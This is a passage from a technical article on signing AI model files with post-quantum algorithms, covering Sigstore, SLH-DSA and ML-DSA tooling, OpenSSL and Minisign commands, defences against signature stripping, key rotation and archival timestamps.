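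The tool's Go version is no closer to supporting hash-based signatures. *Model Transparency Go* (sampras343) lists P-256, P-384 and RSA as the key types it supports in security devices. Cosign, Sigstore's general tool for signing software, has let users choose the algorithm since version 3.0.3, but the choices are also elliptic curves and RSA.

| Tool | Version | ML-DSA | SLH-DSA |
|---|---|---|---|
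| model-signing (Python) | 1.1.1, October 2025 | no | no |
| Model Transparency Go | April 2026 | no | no |
| Cosign | 3.1.3, August 2026 | none announced | none announced |
| OpenSSL | 3.5 and later | yes | yes |
| Minisign 2 | December 2026 | no | yes |

### How Sigstore signs without a long-term key

Sigstore's service works in four steps:

1. The publisher logs in through Google, GitHub or Microsoft and receives a token that names the account. An automated pipeline can use an identity of its own.
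2. The signing program generates a key pair and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio returns a certificate that ties the key to the account for about ten minutes.
3. The program signs the manifest and discards the private key.
4. It records the signature and certificate in Rekor, a public log that only allows additions. Since version 3.0.5, Cosign has also required a signed timestamp with entries in the newer version of Rekor.

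The user tells the verification program which account and login provider to expect. The program checks the certificate, the signature and the evidence that the publisher signed during the ten minutes when the certificate was valid. According to Sigstore, the log also helps to expose a rogue insider, because releasing a model in the company's name leaves a public entry. This works only if someone at the company monitors the log.

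The public key stays in the certificate, so an attacker who can break elliptic curves could recover the discarded private key years later. The attacker would still need evidence that the signature was made during the ten minutes when the certificate was valid, but could forge that too if the timestamp service and the log use elliptic curves. More simply, the attacker could recover Fulcio's private key and issue a certificate in the publisher's name. The algorithms that Sigstore's services use therefore matter more than the publisher's.

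### Why ML-DSA is arriving first

For years Sigstore used P-256 and SHA-256 almost everywhere and gave users no choice. It had good reason to, because attackers can exploit a choice of algorithms. Trail of Bits' *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* gives the example of JSON Web Tokens, a common format for web logins. Each token names the algorithm that protects it, and one permitted name was "none". Some programs accepted tokens marked "none" as valid, so anyone could forge a login by writing "none" and leaving out the signature.

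Trail of Bits, a security company, worked with Sigstore for two years to allow other algorithms without repeating that mistake. A central registry now lists complete combinations, such as P-384 with SHA-384, so nobody can pair a strong signature with a weak hash function. The operator of a log or certificate authority chooses which combinations to accept, and the signed data cannot change that choice. In a demonstration, Trail of Bits set up a private log that accepted only P-521 and 4096-bit RSA, and the log rejected an entry signed with P-256.

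Sigstore (2025) planned to let signing programs experiment with post-quantum keys first. Operators of private instances could then supply their own post-quantum software for the services. The public service would wait for a reliable, vetted implementation in Go's own cryptography package. Sigstore prioritized ML-DSA over SLH-DSA because ML-DSA signatures are smaller, which is sensible for a shared log.

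In March 2026, Sigstore maintainer Hayden-IO proposed adding the smallest ML-DSA parameter set in *Add ML-DSA-44, SHAKE256 algorithm identifiers*. The proposal reserves the larger sets mainly for users with special requirements, such as governments. It supports only the pure version of ML-DSA, and another maintainer noted that programs that always sign a short in-toto statement don't need the pre-hash version.

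A publisher's ML-DSA key adds little security as long as Fulcio signs certificates with an elliptic curve. The public service does not appear to have adopted post-quantum signatures by early December 2026, and Conner's post-quantum certificates and log receipts were prototypes. Version 1.0 of an ML-DSA package for Go came out in September (Go Packages' *mldsa package*), but it is separate from Go's own cryptography package.

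A company can also run its own Sigstore services and point the model-signing library at them with a configuration file. This gives the company control over the services' algorithms, but its users still need verification software that supports those algorithms. Red Hat's *Release Notes* list model signing as a technology preview in its product for running such services.

### A procedure that works now

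The bundle from the model-signing library already contains the manifest, so the publisher can sign the whole bundle file with SLH-DSA. This fits Valsorda's advice to authenticate an exact string of bytes rather than something the software has to reconstruct. It also leaves the bundle unchanged for users who can't verify SLH-DSA yet.

First, the publisher hashes the model and creates the bundle, here with a P-384 key:

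```
model_signing sign key my-model --private_key p384.key --signature model.sig
```

Next, the publisher generates an SLH-DSA key pair with OpenSSL, which is necessary only once, and signs the bundle:

```
openssl genpkey -algorithm SLH-DSA-SHA2-128s -out slh.key
openssl pkey -in slh.key -pubout -out slh.pub
openssl pkeyutl -sign -rawin -inkey slh.key -in model.sig -out model.sig.slh
```

The last file is the signature. The first OpenSSL command stores the private key unencrypted unless the publisher adds an encryption option, so the key belongs on a protected machine. OpenSSL has a deterministic setting, which lets the publisher compute the signature twice and compare the results.

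The publisher then uploads `model.sig.slh` beside `model.sig` and distributes the public key separately. If users take the key from the same page as the model, an attacker who controls that page can replace both. The publisher can print the 32-byte key in documentation, include it in an installer and read it out over the phone. A user's software should pin the key, which means storing it in advance and accepting no other.

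Before loading the model, the user's software runs two checks:

```
openssl pkeyutl -verify -rawin -pubin -inkey slh.pub -in model.sig -sigfile model.sig.slh
model_signing verify key my-model --signature model.sig --public_key p384.pub
```

The first command checks that the publisher's SLH-DSA key signed this bundle. The second verifies the elliptic-curve signature and compares the files with the manifest. The software must stop if either command fails, and it must load the same local copy it just checked. The two signature files should be outside the model folder, or the library may treat the SLH-DSA signature as an unexpected file and reject the model.

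Changing one byte of a test model shows whether verification fails when it should. In an early version of the model-signing library, the command-line tool could report success after a signature had failed to verify, which Sigstore fixed in version 1.0.1. In August 2026, Sigstore released a fix for a flaw in Cosign that let attackers bypass verification by placing a public key in an old-format bundle. Neither flaw came from a weakness in the algorithms, and an independent SLH-DSA check would have limited the damage from both.

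wolfSSL is preparing another option for programs that use the OpenSSL interface. As Ishikiriyama (2026), in *wolfProvider Adds SLH-DSA Post-Quantum Signatures*, described it in August, the software supports all 12 parameter sets but was still under review. It holds messages of up to 64 mebibytes in memory, which is ample for an ordinary bundle but too little for the weights of a large model or for Schrock's 700-megabyte manifest.

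### Minisign 2

Minisign came out in 2015 and is used to sign files such as Zig compiler releases and lists of DNS servers. Version 2, which Denis released on 4 December 2026, replaces Ed25519 with SLH-DSA. It is available in the original program, a Zig version and a Go package.

Keys and signatures have the same format as before, except that they contain the word "minisign2" where the old ones have "minisign". For programs that support both versions, Denis recommends separate file names:

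| File | Recommended name |
|---|---|
| Private key | `minisign2.key` |
| Public key | `minisign2.pub` |
| Signature | the name of the signed file with `.minisig2` added |

In the procedure above, Minisign 2 would replace OpenSSL and produce `model.sig.minisig2`. With Minisign's usual options, the publisher signs the bundle like this:

```
minisign -S -s minisign2.key -x model.sig.minisig2 -t "my-model 2.1, 2026-12-05" -m model.sig
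```

The text after `-t` is a trusted comment, which nobody can change without invalidating the signature. The user's software can compare the version in the comment with the one it expects, which helps against an attacker who offers an old, flawed release as the current one. A publisher using OpenSSL can get the same protection by putting a version file in the model folder, where the manifest covers it.

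Minisign 2 is a good choice for a publisher who wants few settings to get wrong. OpenSSL is better if the publisher needs a particular parameter set or already has procedures built around OpenSSL. Minisign 2 was only days old in early December, so a publisher who adopts it immediately should check that a second implementation accepts its signatures.

### Signature stripping

During the transition, many models will have both an old signature and a new one, and an attacker can delete either. *Hybrid Signature Spectrums* (Bindel, Hale and colleagues) defines a stripping attack as removing one part of a hybrid signature and presenting the remaining part to software that checks only that part.

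One defence is to include evidence in the signed data, such as a label stating that the manifest needs two signatures. If an attacker removes one signature, the label remains, and software that checks for it can detect the removal. Bindel and colleagues call this weak non-separability. Under strong non-separability, a signature taken out of the pair fails verification.

The context field in SLH-DSA and ML-DSA can provide the stronger property against ordinary verifiers. If the publisher signs with the context "hybrid", the second byte of the message that the algorithm signs is 6, the length of that label. A verifier that expects no context puts a 0 there, so the signature fails whatever manifest the attacker presents with it.

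Neither method stops an attacker who has broken one of the algorithms, because he can leave out both the label and the context. The protection has to come from a rule that the user's software already has, as in Trail of Bits' changes to Sigstore. The table assumes that the attacker can forge elliptic-curve signatures:

| Rule in the user's software | Accepts an altered model | Accepts a genuine model with only the old signature |
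|---|---|---|
| Verify whichever signatures are present | yes | yes |
| Accept either signature | yes | yes |
| Require SLH-DSA and ignore the old signature | no | no |
| Require both | no | no |

A rule that verifies whichever signatures are present is an easy mistake to make, because it looks strict in every test with a complete bundle. The rule should instead name the publisher and the required keys, and it should cover all of that publisher's models. If it covers only releases from 2027 onwards, an attacker can label a forgery as a 2026 release.

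The IETF, which writes internet standards, has dealt with stripping for certificates in a new standard. It combines ML-DSA with RSA or an elliptic-curve algorithm in a single composite key and signature, so a forger has to break both algorithms (Ishikiriyama, 2026, *Two Signatures, One Certificate*). Software that doesn't support the combination rejects it instead of checking only half of the signature. The standard doesn't cover SLH-DSA, so a publisher who wants to use it with ML-DSA needs two signatures and a rule that requires both.

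### Re-signing old models and replacing the trusted key

Both safe rules also reject every genuine model that the publisher hasn't signed again. Re-signing therefore has to come before strict verification.

Determinate Systems, which distributes software packages, announced such a plan on 4 December. Christensen (2026) writes in *Determinate Systems is moving to post-quantum cryptography* that the company will add ML-DSA-87 signatures to the packages it already stores. The old Ed25519 signatures will remain available but deprecated. Customers won't have to sign anything again, because the next version of the company's program will include the new public key.

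A model publisher can follow the same plan with SLH-DSA. For 100 models of 140 gigabytes each, hashing takes a little over three hours at 1.23 gigabytes per second, and making all the 128s signatures takes 19 seconds. Making sure that each copy is genuine is harder. The publisher should compare it with offline backups and with digests recorded at release. The old signature is useful evidence only while nobody can forge it, so publishers have a good reason to start now.

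Re-signing also makes an old model look newly approved, so the publisher should either skip releases it withdrew because of a flaw or mark them as superseded in the trusted comment.

Replacing the trusted key takes two updates to the user's software. The first adds the SLH-DSA key, and the second removes the old key once all the models have new signatures. The first update is riskier because existing software probably verifies it using an elliptic-curve signature. If the publisher waits until attackers can forge that signature, the attackers can send users an update containing their own key. Users who also receive the new key through a second channel, such as a printed manual, can check it independently.

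Cosign 3 makes the change easier for companies with private Sigstore services, because it can read all the keys it trusts from one file, according to Sigstore. Companies still have to protect that file during distribution, which they could do with an SLH-DSA signature. For the public service, Sigstore left several questions open in 2025, including whether its current file format can hold both kinds of key, how to prevent stripping, and how users will specify which signatures they accept.

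### Timestamps that outlast the algorithm

If a model has no publisher left to re-sign it, a timestamp can show that the old signature existed before anyone could have forged it. A timestamp service signs a digest of the data together with the current time, so the evidence holds only while the service's signature algorithm remains secure.

Suppose a publisher signed a model in 2025 with an elliptic-curve key, and the timestamp also relies on elliptic curves. In 2026, an archive can have a service with a post-quantum key timestamp the manifest, the signature and the first timestamp together. If elliptic curves are broken by 2030, a forger can produce a signature and a timestamp dated 2025, but not the second timestamp from 2026. The archive adds a third timestamp before the second one's algorithm becomes weak.

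A public log can provide similar evidence without any signature. Anyone who saved the root of the log's Merkle tree in 2026 can later check that an entry was in the log at that time. Independent parties called witnesses can countersign the root, and Hayden-IO expects Sigstore's witnesses to use ML-DSA-44.

Timestamps don't show when an attack became possible. Anthropic reportedly knew of the elliptic-curve vulnerability by October 2026, and someone else may have found it earlier, so a timestamp from 2024 is more convincing than one from November 2026.

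A recent flaw in Sigstore shows that it also matters what the timestamp covers. The software accepted an Ed25519 public key that makes a single signature valid for every message. An Ed25519 verifier checks the equation

S·B = R + h·A

where B is a fixed point on the curve, A is the public key, R and S form the signature, and h is a hash that depends on the message. If A is the curve's neutral element, which changes nothing when added to another point, h·A drops out of the equation and the message no longer matters.

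An attacker with one stolen login token could obtain a ten-minute certificate for this key and have the signature timestamped once. The signature and timestamp would then be valid for any file, indefinitely. The security company Chainguard found the flaw with an AI-based testing system and reported it on 22 November. Sigstore's maintainers released fixes the same day (Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048*).

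No known SLH-DSA key has this defect. An archive can avoid the problem by timestamping the complete bundle, which contains both the manifest and the signature.

### The proposal to use SLH-DSA for archives

*AI Supply Chain Security* (2026), published in May by an independent researcher, proposes a record of where each part of a model came from, with post-quantum signatures at every stage. It uses ML-DSA, alone or in a hybrid, for the working pipeline and describes SLH-DSA as suitable for artefacts kept in long-term archives. The paper leaves empirical validation of the proposal to future work.

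The division makes sense for a pipeline that signs small artefacts thousands of times a day, but less so for a finished model, where 128s adds only a fifth of a second. Age is also an imperfect guide to which models need SLH-DSA. Even if its model is only a week old, a camera with a fixed key cannot add new timestamps or replace old keys, as an archive with active staff can.

An attacker who wants to forge signatures after the algorithm breaks doesn't need to collect anything today, because the public key will still be public then. The paper's name for this danger, "harvest now, forge later", is therefore a weak analogy with recording encrypted traffic.

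The paper also defines a hybrid signature as one where the verifier requires both parts, but describes it as compatible with older software that checks only the elliptic-curve part. Bindel and colleagues warn that requiring both parts can conflict with supporting older software. The second signature doesn't protect users of that software, so a publisher shouldn't count them as having made the transition.

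An archive also has to preserve a program that can read its signatures. In *Cosign v3 is now available*, Sigstore says it plans to remove old functionality in Cosign 4. The maintainers of the model-signing library have already had to restore support for old signatures, in version 1.0.1, because some publishers had used signatures from the experimental version 0.2 in production. They reproduced the original bugs so that those signatures would still verify.
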